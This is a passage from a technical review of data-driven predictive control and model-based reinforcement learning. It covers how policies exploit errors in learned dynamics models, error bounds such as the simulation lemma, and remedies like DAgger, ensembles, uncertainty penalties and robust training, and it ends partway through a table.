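With an error of 1% per step and an effective horizon of 1,000, this allows a difference of 9,990, although no policy can cost more than 1,000. The original proof adds another 1% at every step, so after 200 steps it counts 200% of the probability as wrong. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead track the share that is still right, which is at least $0.99^{200}$, or 13%. This gives the smallest bound that holds in every case:

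$$|J_P(\pi)-J_M(\pi)|\le B=\frac{\delta h(h-1)}{1+\delta(h-1)}.$$

For the same example, $B$ is about 909. Lobel and Parr also show that the plant cost of the policy that is best in the model is at most $2B$ higher than that of the best possible policy. The bound is $2B$ because the model may overestimate the cost of the best possible policy by up to $B$ and underestimate the cost of the chosen one by up to $B$.

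A reversal larger than $\varepsilon$ requires $B$ to exceed $\varepsilon$, because the errors for the two policies must together exceed $2\varepsilon$. Solving $B=\varepsilon$ for $h$ gives the *safe horizon*, the longest effective horizon at which such a reversal is impossible:

$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

For $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.01$, the safe horizon is $(2+\sqrt{400})/2=11$ steps. The total cost can then range from 0 to 11, so a tolerance of 1 is about 9% of the range. Reducing the model error a hundredfold, to 0.0001, extends the safe horizon only to 101 steps. A simpler rule, $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$, gives 10 and 100 steps.

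Reversals can be much smaller than the bound. The paper compares two deliberately poor models of a small task in which the total can reach 10. One has $\delta=0.81$ and a bound of 8.79, but its largest reversal is only 0.66. The other is more accurate by this measure, with $\delta=0.64$ and a bound of 8.52, yet its largest reversal is 4.35. The size of the error is therefore a poor guide to the harm unless one also knows which policies it affects.

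The formula is of little use for a typical DPC model, which predicts a single next state instead of a probability for each possible state. If the model predicts 20.01 degrees and the room reaches 20.00, it has put all its probability on a wrong state, so $\delta=1$ and the safe horizon falls to $1+\varepsilon$, however small the temperature error. The earlier bound from *SD-DPC*, which uses the distance between predicted and actual states, suits such models better.

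### Early cases

The best-known case comes from a video game in which the player dodges fireballs and the score is the number of steps survived, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained a neural network on 10,000 games played at random, then used it in place of the game to train a policy. They trained the policy's 1,088 weights by evolution, which uses scores but not derivatives.

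In early experiments, the policy learned to move in ways that stopped the model's monsters from shooting, or made fireballs disappear as they formed. Neither trick works in the real game. The policy received the model's internal state as an input, which Ha and Schmidhuber thought made such tricks easier to find. The float's DPC policy receives only measured positions, targets and limits.

They then varied the model's *temperature*, which controls how random its predictions are. The table gives average scores in the model and in the real game.

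| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A policy that moved at random scored 210 in the game, so the policy that scored almost perfectly in the model played the game no better than chance. But training may not have selected this policy for exploiting the model's error. At a temperature of 0.10, the model's monsters never shot, whatever the player did, so almost any policy would have survived and training had nothing to learn from. The disappearing fireballs are a clearer example of exploitation, because the policy had to move in a particular way to benefit from the error.

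Kurutach and colleagues studied a method closer to DPC. They fitted a neural network to data from simulated robots, trained a policy by backpropagating through it, ran the policy to collect more data, and repeated these steps. The policy tended to move into regions with little data, where the model's errors made the policy look better than it was. Backpropagation was also unstable over long horizons. Replacing it with a method that learns from sampled rewards made training more stable and improved the final policies.

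The change did not stop exploitation. With a single model of a swimming robot, the predicted performance rose towards the end of each round of policy training while the real performance fell, as in the one-weight example above. Since this method used no model derivatives, inaccurate gradients cannot explain the result. Training the policy on several models at once, which a later section discusses, reduced the problem.

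### Recent evidence

*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) compares an agent that collects its own data with agents trained only on existing recordings, as in the basic DPC recipe. In one task, only the agent that collected its own data succeeded. When its model wrongly predicted a high reward somewhere, the policy went there, and the new data corrected the model. For the other agents, the gap between predicted and real performance persisted. Unfamiliar states alone may have caused some of their failures, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of selection.

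*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) illustrates exploitation with a maze in which a faulty model lets an agent pass through a wall and reach the goal in three steps instead of seven. In the experiments, models trained on 500 recorded moves predicted about 84 to 88% of moves correctly. The researchers then repaired the models using judgements about which of two predicted trajectories looked more realistic. They measured the models' accuracy, but not how often a trained policy exploited the remaining errors.

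They also cite a robotaxi that kept driving because its model did not include a pedestrian trapped underneath it. This model error was dangerous, but they give no indication that an optimiser chose the car's behaviour because of the error.

*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence that exploitation can be small. At every step, its controller uses a trained policy to propose five input sequences, improves each with one gradient step through a learned model, and applies the first input of the best sequence. Spieler and Behnke tested it on Acrobot Swingup, a simulated two-link pendulum with chaotic motion, and compared predicted with actual returns (total rewards) over ten test episodes for each of three training runs.

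The differences were small, so the controller probably did not exploit the model much. Spieler and Behnke suggest this was because the model predicted only 15 steps ahead, which limited the build-up of errors, and because the controller replanned after every measurement. *When to Trust Your Model*, a 2019 reinforcement-learning paper, supports the first explanation. It found that short rollouts together with several models were enough to prevent exploitation in its experiments.

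It may also have helped that the training method kept collecting data with the current controller, so it could correct model errors that the policy had found. The search was also limited to one gradient step on five candidates, which may have helped, although the policy that produced them had already trained in the model for a long time. Basic DPC neither replans with the model nor collects new data.

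A small gap for the trained policy doesn't show that the model ranks other policies correctly, because the model may still underrate a better one. The same paper gives an example from Dog Run, in which a simulated dog has to run. The researchers used a value function trained alongside a weak policy to predict the returns of a much stronger one. It greatly underestimated them and gave almost the same prediction for every episode, probably because its training data contained few examples of good running. An optimiser that relied on those predictions would be unlikely to choose the stronger policy.

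## How can the model be trained so that its errors do less harm?

No learned model matches its plant everywhere, but engineers can influence where the errors occur and how much they affect the policy. They can change the training loss, the training data or the model's form, or they can do without a learned model.

| Method | Failure it addresses | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step prediction loss | Errors that accumulate over a rollout | More computation per update |
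| Test signals added to the inputs | Uncertain input sensitivity | Disturbing the plant |
| New recordings under each trained policy | States missing from the data | Running unproven policies on the plant |
| Penalty on derivative error | Misleading gradients | Approximate derivatives from another source |
| Known physics with a learned remainder | Implausible behaviour where data are scarce | Equations that are roughly right |
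| Training the model for the control task | Objective mismatch | A plant or simulator on which to score the controller |
| Preference labels | Obvious errors in predicted trajectories | Many comparisons |
| Differentiable physics solver | Errors of a learned model | A solver rewritten to provide gradients |

### Predicting several steps ahead

Training the float's model on 32-step predictions penalized errors that built up over those steps. A simple example shows how this can help. Suppose a room keeps 90% of its temperature deviation from one hour to the next. The deviation has a standard deviation of 1 degree, and the thermometer adds random errors of 0.5 degrees. A model fitted to one-step predictions learns a factor of 0.72 instead of 0.9, because the noise hides part of the relationship between successive readings. It predicts that 4% of the deviation will remain after ten hours, when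 the true figure is 35%, so heating the room in advance would look wasteful.

Fitting the same model to predictions one to ten hours ahead reduces the error but does not remove it. The fitted factor is about 0.86 per hour, which leaves 22% after ten hours.

Training on longer rollouts does little for the other failures described earlier. The model fitted to recordings from the old thermostat predicted perfectly over any number of steps under that thermostat, so a loss computed over more steps would not have revealed its error. Longer rollouts also make each update slower, and their gradients can explode or vanish, as the policy's can. *Unrolled gradients in disguise* (2026) therefore keeps the training rollouts short and adds a penalty on derivative error.

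Another option is to train the model to predict each step of the horizon separately, from the starting state and the planned inputs, so that predicted states never feed back into it. *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (2026) notes that this partly avoids accumulated error and has worked in MPC. The approach would suit DPC in which the policy computes all its inputs at the start, but the model has more to learn from the same recordings.

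Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that one-step data are in theory sufficient, without a multi-step loss, if the policy also accounts for all remaining uncertainty about the model. Tracking that uncertainty is usually too difficult computationally.

### Exciting the plant

If the recorded inputs barely affect the plant, changing the loss cannot recover the missing information. The engineer has to add a test signal.

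The room from the earlier examples follows $x'=x+1.1u$, with random disturbances of 0.3 degrees. With inputs of only 0.05 kilowatts, 100 recordings left a standard error of 0.6 in the heater's estimated effect. Adding a random signal $r$ with a standard deviation of 0.5 kilowatts to the old controller's output, so that $u=-0.5x+r$, reduces the standard error to 0.06. A policy designed to remove a deviation in one step would then remove at least 90% of it on the plant about 95% of the time. During the experiment, the room's temperature would vary by about 0.7 degrees, which the occupants might accept.

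Ideally, the engineer would choose the experiment that leads to the best controller. Gevers describes this as minimising the average loss in performance from designing the controller with the fitted model instead of the true plant. In practice, this calculation has to use a preliminary model in place of the true plant. *Dual control* is an older idea in which the controller chooses every input both to control the plant and to learn about it, but computing these inputs exactly is intractable even in very simple cases.

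An easier measure is to filter the recordings before fitting, so that the loss gives more weight to the frequencies that matter for control. This helps a simple model fit those frequencies well when it can't fit all of them. Filtering can't add information about frequencies that the inputs never excited. Varied data don't guarantee good control either. In the tokamak study, the most varied dataset gave the best forecasts but not the longest runs.

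### Collecting data under the current policy

A test signal around the old operating point does not reach the states a new policy will visit. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this matters even if the model's average error is low.

Suppose 1% of the recordings come from rooms above 22 degrees, but the new policy spends 20% of its time there. A model with an average error of 0.01 degrees on the recordings could have an error of 1 degree in those warm rooms and none elsewhere. Under the new policy, its average error would be 0.2 degrees, twenty times as large.

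Let $c_\pi$ be the largest such ratio for a policy $\pi$, over all combinations of state and input. If the optimiser finds the best policy $\hat\pi$ in a model fitted once, the extra cost compared with any other policy $\pi'$ is at most

$$J_P(\hat\pi)-J_P(\pi')\le \frac{c_{\hat\pi}+c_{\pi'}}{2}\,\Gamma\,\varepsilon.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the model's average error on the training data and $\Gamma$ is a constant that grows with the square of the effective horizon. The engineer can keep $c_{\pi'}$ small by recording data in regions a good policy is likely to visit. But $c_{\hat\pi}$ depends on the policy that training will produce, which nobody knows in advance, and model exploitation makes a large $c_{\hat\pi}$ more likely.

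Ross and Bagnell's remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), is a version of the cycle used in identification for control, which repeats modelling, controller design and data recording. In each round, half the new data come from running the current policy and half from a fixed exploration procedure, such as an expert controller. The engineer then refits the model to all the data collected so far.

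Each state is now at most twice as common under the current policy as in that round's new data. The bound for the best policy found over all the rounds becomes $c_{\pi'}\,\Gamma\,\bar\varepsilon$, which no longer contains the ratio $c_{\hat\pi}$. Here $\bar\varepsilon$ is the average error of the successive models on the new data.

The exploration half is necessary because the loop could otherwise settle on a mediocre policy and a model that is accurate only in the states that policy visits. The guarantee holds even if the model cannot match the plant exactly. If every policy found is poor, either the exploration missed the states that good policies visit, or no available model fits the collected data well.

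They tested this on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four inputs, using optimal controllers computed from linear models. For the hovering task, they collected 100 transitions per round for 50 or 100 rounds. DAgger eventually performed well with all three exploration procedures, but fitting a model to the same amount of data from exploration alone worked with only one procedure in each test. An earlier method that used the expert only in the first round improved at first, then plateaued.

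DPC can use the same loop, since retraining the policy often takes only minutes. Running unproven policies on the plant is a bigger problem than the retraining time. In the helicopter experiment, a training run ended when the helicopter strayed too far from hovering. A real plant would need a backup controller to take over at that point.

### Penalizing derivative errors

More data improve a model's derivatives only indirectly. An engineer who has an approximate source of derivatives can include them in the loss. Jackson and colleagues, whose quadrotor and aeroplane results appeared earlier, fit their models by minimising what is essentially

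$$(1-\alpha)\sum_j\|F(x_j,u_j)-x_j'\|^2+\alpha\sum_j\left(\|A_j-\tilde A_j\|^2+\|B_j-\tilde B_j\|^2\right).$$

$A_j$ and $B_j$ are the learned model's derivatives at recording $j$, and $\tilde A_j$ and $\tilde B_j$ are those of a simplified physical model. The number $\alpha$ reflects how much the engineer trusts the physical model.

In the room with tiny inputs, weight decay of 0.3 had pulled the heater's estimated effect from 1.1 down to 0.5, which led to an unstable policy. Suppose a rough physical calculation gives 0.9. Replacing the penalty $0.3b^2$ with $0.3(b-0.9)^2$ gives an estimate of 0.99, and the resulting policy overshoots by only 11%. But if someone enters the physical value with the wrong sign, as −0.9, the estimate becomes 0.009, the policy's gain rises to 110, and the heater swings between its limits. Jackson and colleagues warn about this danger.

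In another of their simulations, an MPC controller had to stabilise a pole on a cart, and the physical model ignored friction between the cart and the floor. MPC with the physical model alone failed once the friction coefficient exceeded 0.1, but the model's derivatives still helped with training at higher friction. At 0.3, ordinary fitting needed 15 training trajectories, and the derivative penalty reduced this to 2. At 0.6, ordinary fitting no longer worked, but 12 trajectories were enough with the penalty.

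The computation grows quickly with the number of states, because the number of entries in $A_j$ is the square of that number. The penalty in *Unrolled gradients in disguise* reduces the computation by comparing derivatives only along the direction in which the state is moving. Its formula has no control input, so DPC would need another term for the input sensitivity.

*Sobolev training* fits a model to both values and derivatives. *Differentiable Information Enhanced Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes the derivatives from a differentiable simulator, so that policy training can use longer rollouts. *Warm Starting Neural Dynamics Models From Few Jacobian Samples* (2026) uses a few known derivatives to give the model a better starting point before reinforcement learning begins.

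A different penalty keeps the model's derivatives small. *Towards Unraveling and Improving Generalization in World Models* (2025) found that this penalty raised the rewards of reinforcement-learning agents when the images they received were noisy, and in most tests with altered dynamics. Small derivatives with respect to the state stop errors from growing, but a penalty that also shrinks the input sensitivity could cause the same problem as weight decay in the heated room.

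### Known physics with a learned remainder

Instead of using physics only as a penalty, an engineer can build it into the model:

$$F(x,u)=F_{\text{phys}}(x,u)+R_\theta(x,u).$$

The function $F_{\text{phys}}$ contains the known equations, and the remainder $R_\theta$ learns what they leave out. A penalty on the size of $R_\theta$ keeps the model close to the known equations where data are scarce. Ross and Bagnell's hover model had this form, starting from known matrices $A$ and $B$ and learning corrections to both, with a penalty that weakened as data accumulated. For a linear model like theirs, penalizing the corrections is the same as penalizing differences between the model's derivatives and those of the known equations.

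The neural network that learns the remainder needs restrictions. For the drone that balanced a ball, it nearly cancelled the predicted effect of the drone's commands within the controller's horizon. One precaution is to let the remainder depend on the state but not on the input, so that the predicted effect of the input comes entirely from the physics.

This can resolve an ambiguity that extra recordings cannot. Under the old controller $u=-0.5x$, every model $x'=ax+bu$ with $a-0.5b=0.45$ fitted the room's data equally well. If physics fixes $b$ at 0.9, the data give $a=0.9$ and the best gain is 1. On the plant, where the heater's true effect is 1.1, that gain leaves only a tenth of the deviation after one step, because the error in $a$ largely compensates for the error in $b$.

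### Training the model for the control task

The methods so far still reward accurate predictions, of values or of derivatives. The most direct answer to objective mismatch is to judge the model by the controller it produces. Wei and colleagues reviewed 46 papers that address the mismatch and sorted them into four categories:

- *Distribution correction* reweights the training data or the predicted rewards to allow for differences between model and plant, or between the old policy and the new one.
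- *Control as inference* treats success at the task as an event with a probability, and derives the losses of both model and policy from it.
- *Value equivalence* asks only that the model give the right values for future reward, even if it predicts the states themselves badly. It has been the most common approach.
- *Differentiable planning* passes gradients through the optimiser, so that the control result itself can adjust the model.

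For DPC, the differentiable-planning loss with an added prediction term would be

$$\min_\theta\ J_P(w_\theta)+\lambda L_{\text{pred}}(\theta),\qquad w_\theta=\arg\min_w J_M(w;\theta).$$

The policy weights $w_\theta$ minimize $J_M$, the cost in a model with parameters $\theta$, and $J_P$ is the cost on the plant. Changing the model changes the best policy, so computing the exact gradient of $J_P$ with respect to $\theta$ would require differentiating through a complete training run. This is easier with MPC, because the solver computes the input directly from the model. A related method, covered in later sections, trains a building's model and DPC policy together.

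The best-documented results come from *economic MPC*, in which the objective is money instead of tracking a target. *End-to-End Reinforcement Learning of Koopman Models for Economic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2023) introduced the approach. It uses *Koopman models*, in which a neural network converts the measured state into a longer list of numbers $z$. Because $z$ follows a linear rule, $z_{t+1}=Az_t+Bu_t$, the optimization problem is much easier to solve than with an ordinary neural network.

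Mayfrank, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *Task-optimal data-driven surrogate models for eNMPC via differentiable simulation and optimization*, applied it to a simulated chemical reactor that needs cooling. A storage tank allows the controller to shift production, and the cooling it needs, to hours when electricity is cheap. They first fitted the model to simulated recordings, then adjusted it to maximise the sum of

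$$r_t=\alpha\,(\bar q-q_t)\,p_t\,\Delta t-v_t.$$

Here $q_t$ is the coolant flow, $\bar q$ its value in steady production, $p_t$ the electricity price and $\Delta t$ one hour. The penalty $v_t$ grows with the square of any limit violation. The reward does not include prediction accuracy. They compared adjusting the model with PPO, which uses sampled rewards, and with SHAC, which passes gradients through the simulator and the MPC solver. The table gives results for about half a year of electricity prices not used in training, with costs relative to steady production.

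| Model training | Cost | Steps with a broken limit | Average violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 0.88 | 19.9% | 5.1% of the permitted range |
| Prediction, then PPO | 0.90 | 17.6% | 1.3% |
| Prediction, then SHAC | 0.90 | 0% | None |

The SHAC-trained model eliminated the violations but slightly reduced the savings. PPO started from the same model and used the same reward, but some PPO runs did not improve on the original model. The training method therefore mattered as much as the objective.

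Mayfrank, Dernek and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Reinforcement Learning of Koopman Models for eNMPC*, used PPO to scale the method up to a simulated plant that separates nitrogen from air and has 119 dynamic states. In a three-day test, violations fell from 16.3% of steps to none, and savings rose from 1% to 2%. Only three of the five training runs improved the controller substantially, and each took about two days. No run improved until they replaced hard limits inside the MPC problem with smooth penalties. Those penalties began slightly inside the real limits, which may explain part of the reduction in violations.

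Both studies trained and tested their controllers on the same simulator. Mayfrank and colleagues warn that a model adjusted in this way may fit the simulator's errors and do worse on the real process.

### Keeping a task-trained model accurate elsewhere

A model tuned to one task can also become wrong for others. In the heated room, the best gain for removing a deviation in one step is $a/b$. The true model, $x'=x+1.1u$, and a wrong one, $x'=0.5x+0.55u$, both give a gain of 0.91, so the control result is the same for both. If energy becomes expensive and the objective changes to minimising $x'^2+u^2$, the true model gives a gain of 0.50 but the wrong one gives 0.21, so the controller heats a cold room less than half as much as it should.

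The prediction term $\lambda L_{\text{pred}}$ prevents this. Among models that control equally well, it favours the one that fits the recordings best, provided their fits differ. A large $\lambda$ makes training close to ordinary prediction training, while a small one allows the model to drift away from the recordings.

In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) build a similar balance into a single objective for the model and policy. A separate classifier network learns to distinguish real transitions from predicted ones. The model then learns to predict next states that have high value and that the classifier cannot easily distinguish from real ones. Policy training uses the same classifier term, so the policy gains little from transitions that could not happen.

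The resulting model is optimistic by design. Suppose an action leads to a return of 1 or 3 with equal probability, so the true average is 2. The best model under this objective predicts the higher return 75% of the time, for an average of 2.5. The realism term corrects the overestimate: adding the average of $\log(p/q)$ to the average log return gives exactly $\log 2$, where $p$ and $q$ are the true and predicted probabilities of each outcome. In general, the objective never exceeds the logarithm of the true expected return if the classifier is perfect. In practice, the classifier is imperfect and the algorithm follows the theory only loosely.

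### Repairing a model from preferences

When new recordings are too expensive or dangerous to collect, people may still be able to spot impossible predictions. RENEW, the method of Bhamidipaty and colleagues that repaired the faulty maze models, turns such judgements into a training loss. For two trajectories $\sigma^0$ and $\sigma^1$, the model's probability that a person finds $\sigma^0$ more realistic is

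$$P(\sigma^0\succ\sigma^1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell(\sigma^0)-\ell(\sigma^1))}},$$

where $\ell$ is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a trajectory. Training raises the probability of the recorded judgements. The question has to be about realism. Someone asked which trajectory is better might choose the one that passes through a wall, because it reaches the goal sooner.

Comparisons carry so little information that learning simple games from scratch took about a million of them to reach an accuracy comparable to that from 1,000 recorded transitions. RENEW therefore starts from a trained model and collects comparisons mostly for situations in which several copies of the model make different predictions. With 1,600 comparisons, it raised the share of correctly predicted moves in a 10-by-10 maze from 87.6% to 97.2%, while choosing the situations at random gave 93.2%. The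 advantage was smaller in a 20-by-20 maze, where RENEW reached 94.9% and random choice 93.2%.

A program that knew the true dynamics, rather than people, made the judgements. On two simple tasks with continuous states, choosing situations at random gave lower errors than RENEW at the setting that worked best in the games. This result makes the method a poor match for most plants that use DPC. A person can see that a ball has passed through a wall, but would not notice that a predicted motor current is 5% too high.

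### Differentiating through a physics solver

The last option is to do without a learned model, as *Torch-DPhys* does for the facility with three fluid loops. Its policy, a recurrent network with 128 hidden units, receives 12 simulated sensor readings and the power demand. Once a second, it sets the heater power, two pumps and the flow in the third loop. The training loss penalizes heater temperatures above 97 °C, which leaves a margin below the 100 °C limit.

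Choosing the loss weights took 160 training runs. The four best policies followed four demand profiles with average errors of 99 to 157 watts, and the heater never exceeded 94.5 °C.

Solvers of this kind find each new state by iterating until the physical equations balance, and backpropagating through every iteration takes a lot of time and memory. The alternative is to differentiate the balanced equations directly, much as differentiable MPC does with the KKT conditions. In a test on a single fluid loop, this cut the backward pass from 268 seconds to 27 and reduced memory use by a factor of eight.

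Errors in the physics remain, because the equations simplify the real flow and parameters such as heat-transfer rates may be wrong. The solver also adds error by dividing space and time into small steps. In a separate reactor simulation, shortening the time step changed the inlet pressure by 5.8% of the total pressure drop.

The same gradients can help correct wrong parameters. *Torch-DPhys* recovered a loop's pump head and heating power to within 0.06% by fitting noise-free data from another simulator. It tested its control policy only on the solver used for training, so the test does not show how the policy would perform on the facility. It also did not compare that policy with one trained through a learned model, which would have shown how much the physics solver improves control.

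## How can a policy be trained so that it does not rely on model errors?

Even a carefully trained model has undetected errors, so an engineer can also train the policy to gain less from them or to keep working despite them. Most methods for this come from reinforcement learning, but DPC can use them too because they change only the rollouts, the cost or the policy's inputs.

### Training on several models

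An *ensemble* is a group of models that differ by chance, for example because each started from different random weights or was trained on a different random sample of the recordings. With an ensemble, DPC runs every scenario through several members and follows the gradient of the average cost, so an error in one member has less influence. In the earlier example with 100 equally good policies, random prediction errors made the policy with the lowest predicted cost seem 10 euros cheaper than it was. Averaging five models with independent errors would reduce that error to about 4.50 euros.

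Kurutach and colleagues found that their policies exploited errors in a single model of a swimming robot, so they used an ensemble of models instead. A randomly chosen model predicted each step. They trained the policy using sampled rewards and stopped when it no longer improved in at least 70% of the models.

Members also tend to disagree where data are missing. In the room with tiny recorded inputs, noise left the heater's effect uncertain by about 0.6 degrees per kilowatt, so models fitted to different samples would differ by roughly that much. Their predictions would differ by only 0.03 degrees for a typical recorded input of 0.05 kilowatts, but by 1.2 degrees for an input of 2 kilowatts, a sign that the data don't support such a large input.

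But disagreement can't reveal an error that all the members share. In the earlier ventilation example, five models that all use a constant rate of heat loss would make the same wrong prediction at 24 degrees.

Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, tested a published ensemble for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Its five members have separate output layers but share 89% of their parameters. After 100 predicted steps, disagreement among the members ranked the prediction errors well (correlation 0.90) but greatly understated their size. Only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated estimate. In a separate comparison, five independently trained models were twice as well calibrated as models with shared parameters, but still far too confident.

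Missing data caused a more basic failure. Singh had 10,000 recorded steps, and the robot never fell in any of them. Single models fitted to these recordings predicted a fall in at most 0.2% of episodes, but the policies trained in those models with PPO fell in all 80 test episodes on a separate physics simulator. Using a five-member model trained on the same recordings did not solve the problem, since one of the two policies trained in it fell every time and the other stood still.

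An ensemble also takes more computation. Singh's five-member model took about 4.5 hours to train and a single network took less than one hour. The ensemble also took twice as long to predict each step.

### Penalizing uncertain predictions

Instead of only averaging over the models, training can charge the policy for visiting states where the model may be wrong. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract an estimate of the model error from the reward. With costs, the equivalent is to add it:

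$$\tilde\ell(x,u)=\ell(x,u)+\lambda\,e(x,u),$$

where $e(x,u)$ is the estimated error of the next predicted state and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

With a suitable $\lambda$, the penalized cost is never lower than the policy's cost on the plant. To see why, let $V(x)$ be the total cost on the plant from state $x$ onwards. At each step of a rollout the model predicts $F(x_t,u_t)$, while the plant would have moved to $G(x_t,u_t)$. The model therefore misjudges the future cost by $V(F)-V(G)$. Adding up these differences along the model's rollout gives exactly the gap between the two total costs:

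$$J_M(\pi)-J_P(\pi)=\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t+1}\left[V(F(x_t,u_t))-V(G(x_t,u_t))\right].$$

Suppose that $V$ changes by at most $L$ for each unit of change in the state, and that $e$ is never smaller than the true error. Each bracket is then at most $L\,e(x_t,u_t)$ in size. Setting $\lambda=\gamma L$ gives

$$J_P(\pi)\le J_M(\pi)+\lambda\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t e(x_t,u_t).$$

In terms of rewards, the penalized return is a lower bound on the real return, so a policy can no longer score better in training than it does on the plant. The plant cost of the best penalized policy also exceeds that of any other policy $\pi'$ by at most $2\lambda$ times the total estimated error along the rollout of $\pi'$. The trained policy therefore does nearly as well as the best policy that stays where the model is accurate.

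The earlier example with one weight shows the drawback. The true cost was $2+(w-1)^2$, and the model underestimated it by $w^2/2$. Suppose the engineer adds $\lambda$ times exactly that error to the predicted cost.

| $\lambda$ | Chosen weight | Penalized cost in the model | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 2.11 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 2.25 |
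| 10 | 0.18 | 2.82 | 2.67 |

The policy still exploits the model's errors if the penalty is too weak, but a penalty that is too strong keeps it close to the old policy at $w=0$, so it misses most of the possible improvement.

Engineers know neither $L$ nor the true error, so they have to tune $\lambda$. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes a valid error bound, and they use the variance predicted by the learned models in place of that bound. If all the models make the same error, $e$ can be close to zero where that error is large, and no value of $\lambda$ will help.

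In DPC, a penalty on disagreement between the models can also guide the gradient, since backpropagating through it would push the rollout towards states where the models agree. Spieler and Behnke use a similar penalty in their online search, based on the disagreement between several value functions.

Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, used the penalty on real robots. They built the ensemble that Singh later tested, and trained policies inside it with PPO over rollouts of 100 steps, or two seconds. Policies trained with a small penalty earned high rewards in the model but were unreliable outside it, while a large penalty often made the robot stand still or barely move. The method worked at $\lambda=1$, and they ran its policies on ANYmal D and on a humanoid, the Unitree G1. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation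 Based on Epistemic Uncertainty for Efficient Offline World Model* (2026) found the same trade-off on a simulated ANYmal D, where a stronger penalty brought the predicted reward closer to the simulator's but also lowered it.

Li and colleagues also trained a policy from about an hour of fall-free recordings of the real ANYmal D. They say it performed reasonably well partly because the penalty kept it near the recorded motion. Singh's fall-free recordings covered only 200 seconds, so a penalty may need more data around the normal motion to be useful.

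The penalty can also lead the policy to abandon the task. In another of Singh's tests, the ensemble members' predictions differed so much that the penalties for walking exceeded the rewards. During training, the predicted episodes shrank from 228 steps to one because the policy learned to end each episode immediately. DPC's horizon is fixed, so its policy can't avoid penalties by ending the episode early, but it could still learn to do very little.

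It is hard to choose one value of $\lambda$ because the disagreement may understate the error by a different factor at each step. For the published ANYmal D ensemble, Singh would have had to multiply the disagreement by 6.6 after one step and by 31 after 100 steps to cover 68% of outcomes.

An uncertainty penalty is also a poor substitute for a penalty on constraint violations. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, simulated a robot moving among fixed and moving obstacles, using MPC with sampled input sequences. Penalizing disagreement between models raised the collision rate from 26% to 34%, probably because it steered the robot towards places that were predictable but close to obstacles. Penalizing closeness to obstacles instead reduced the rate to 1%. The cost function otherwise included only the distance to the goal, so the experiment doesn't show that an uncertainty penalty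 would do harm when the cost function already discourages collisions.

### Starting short rollouts from recorded states

Another safeguard is to stop each rollout before large errors build up. *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) introduced MBPO, which starts each rollout from a recorded state and runs it for only a few steps. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains the policy on a mixture of recorded and predicted steps, with a value function to account for later rewards.

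In the earlier drift table, a growth factor of 1.1 allowed an error of up to 11.6 after 50 steps, but only 0.06 after five. In DPC, the engineer could get the same benefit by drawing starting states from the recordings and shortening the horizon.

Training on short rollouts makes a policy less able to plan ahead, as short gradient windows do. A house controller that acts every 15 minutes can't learn from five-step rollouts to preheat for a price rise three hours away, unless the final penalty or a value function accounts for the benefit. That penalty or value function may be based on the faulty model, or on data recorded under a less capable policy.

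Shorter rollouts don't help if the first step is wrong, as in the room whose heater was more than twice as strong as the model predicted. Starting rollouts only from recorded states also leaves the policy untrained in other states. If the recordings cover 19 to 21 degrees, the policy gets no training in recovering from 15 degrees after a power cut.

Recent work has moved towards longer rollouts. Li and colleagues use 100 steps and rely on the penalty to keep the policy where the model's predictions are reliable. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) questions whether policies trained from recordings need either penalties or short rollouts. Ni, Derman and colleagues train a policy to do well on average over many models that are plausible given the data.

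Cutting rollouts short according to uncertainty has also had mixed results. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation* did this while training the model. In one example, the resulting model predicted coherent motion for 160 steps, while the predictions of a model trained on fixed eight-step rollouts broke down sooner. But policies trained in the two kinds of models showed no clear difference.

### Training for a range of plants

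Ensemble members differ only as much as the data and the fitting procedure allow. An engineer can instead choose a range of possible plants directly, for example by varying the heater's strength or the insulation of the walls. If $\theta$ describes one such plant, DPC can minimise the average cost or the worst cost:

$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[J(w;\theta)\right]\qquad\text{or}\qquad \min_w\ \max_\theta\ J(w;\theta).$$

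Roboticists call the first approach *domain randomization*, and control engineers call the second *robust control*. Ni and colleagues show that an uncertainty penalty is a softer form of worst-case training, in which the policy is optimized for unfavourable models close to the learned one.

Take a room that follows $x'=x+bu$, where the heater's effect $b$ lies somewhere between 0.5 and 1.1. Under the policy $u=-kx$, each step multiplies the temperature error by $1-bk$. This multiplier is largest in size at one end of the range, so the best worst case makes the two ends equally bad:

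$$1-0.5k=-(1-1.1k),\qquad k=\frac{2}{1.6}=1.25.$$

The worst multiplier is then 0.375 in size.

| Training | Gain $k$ | Multiplier if $b=0.5$ | Multiplier if $b=1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| For $b=0.5$ only | 2.00 | 0 | −1.20 |
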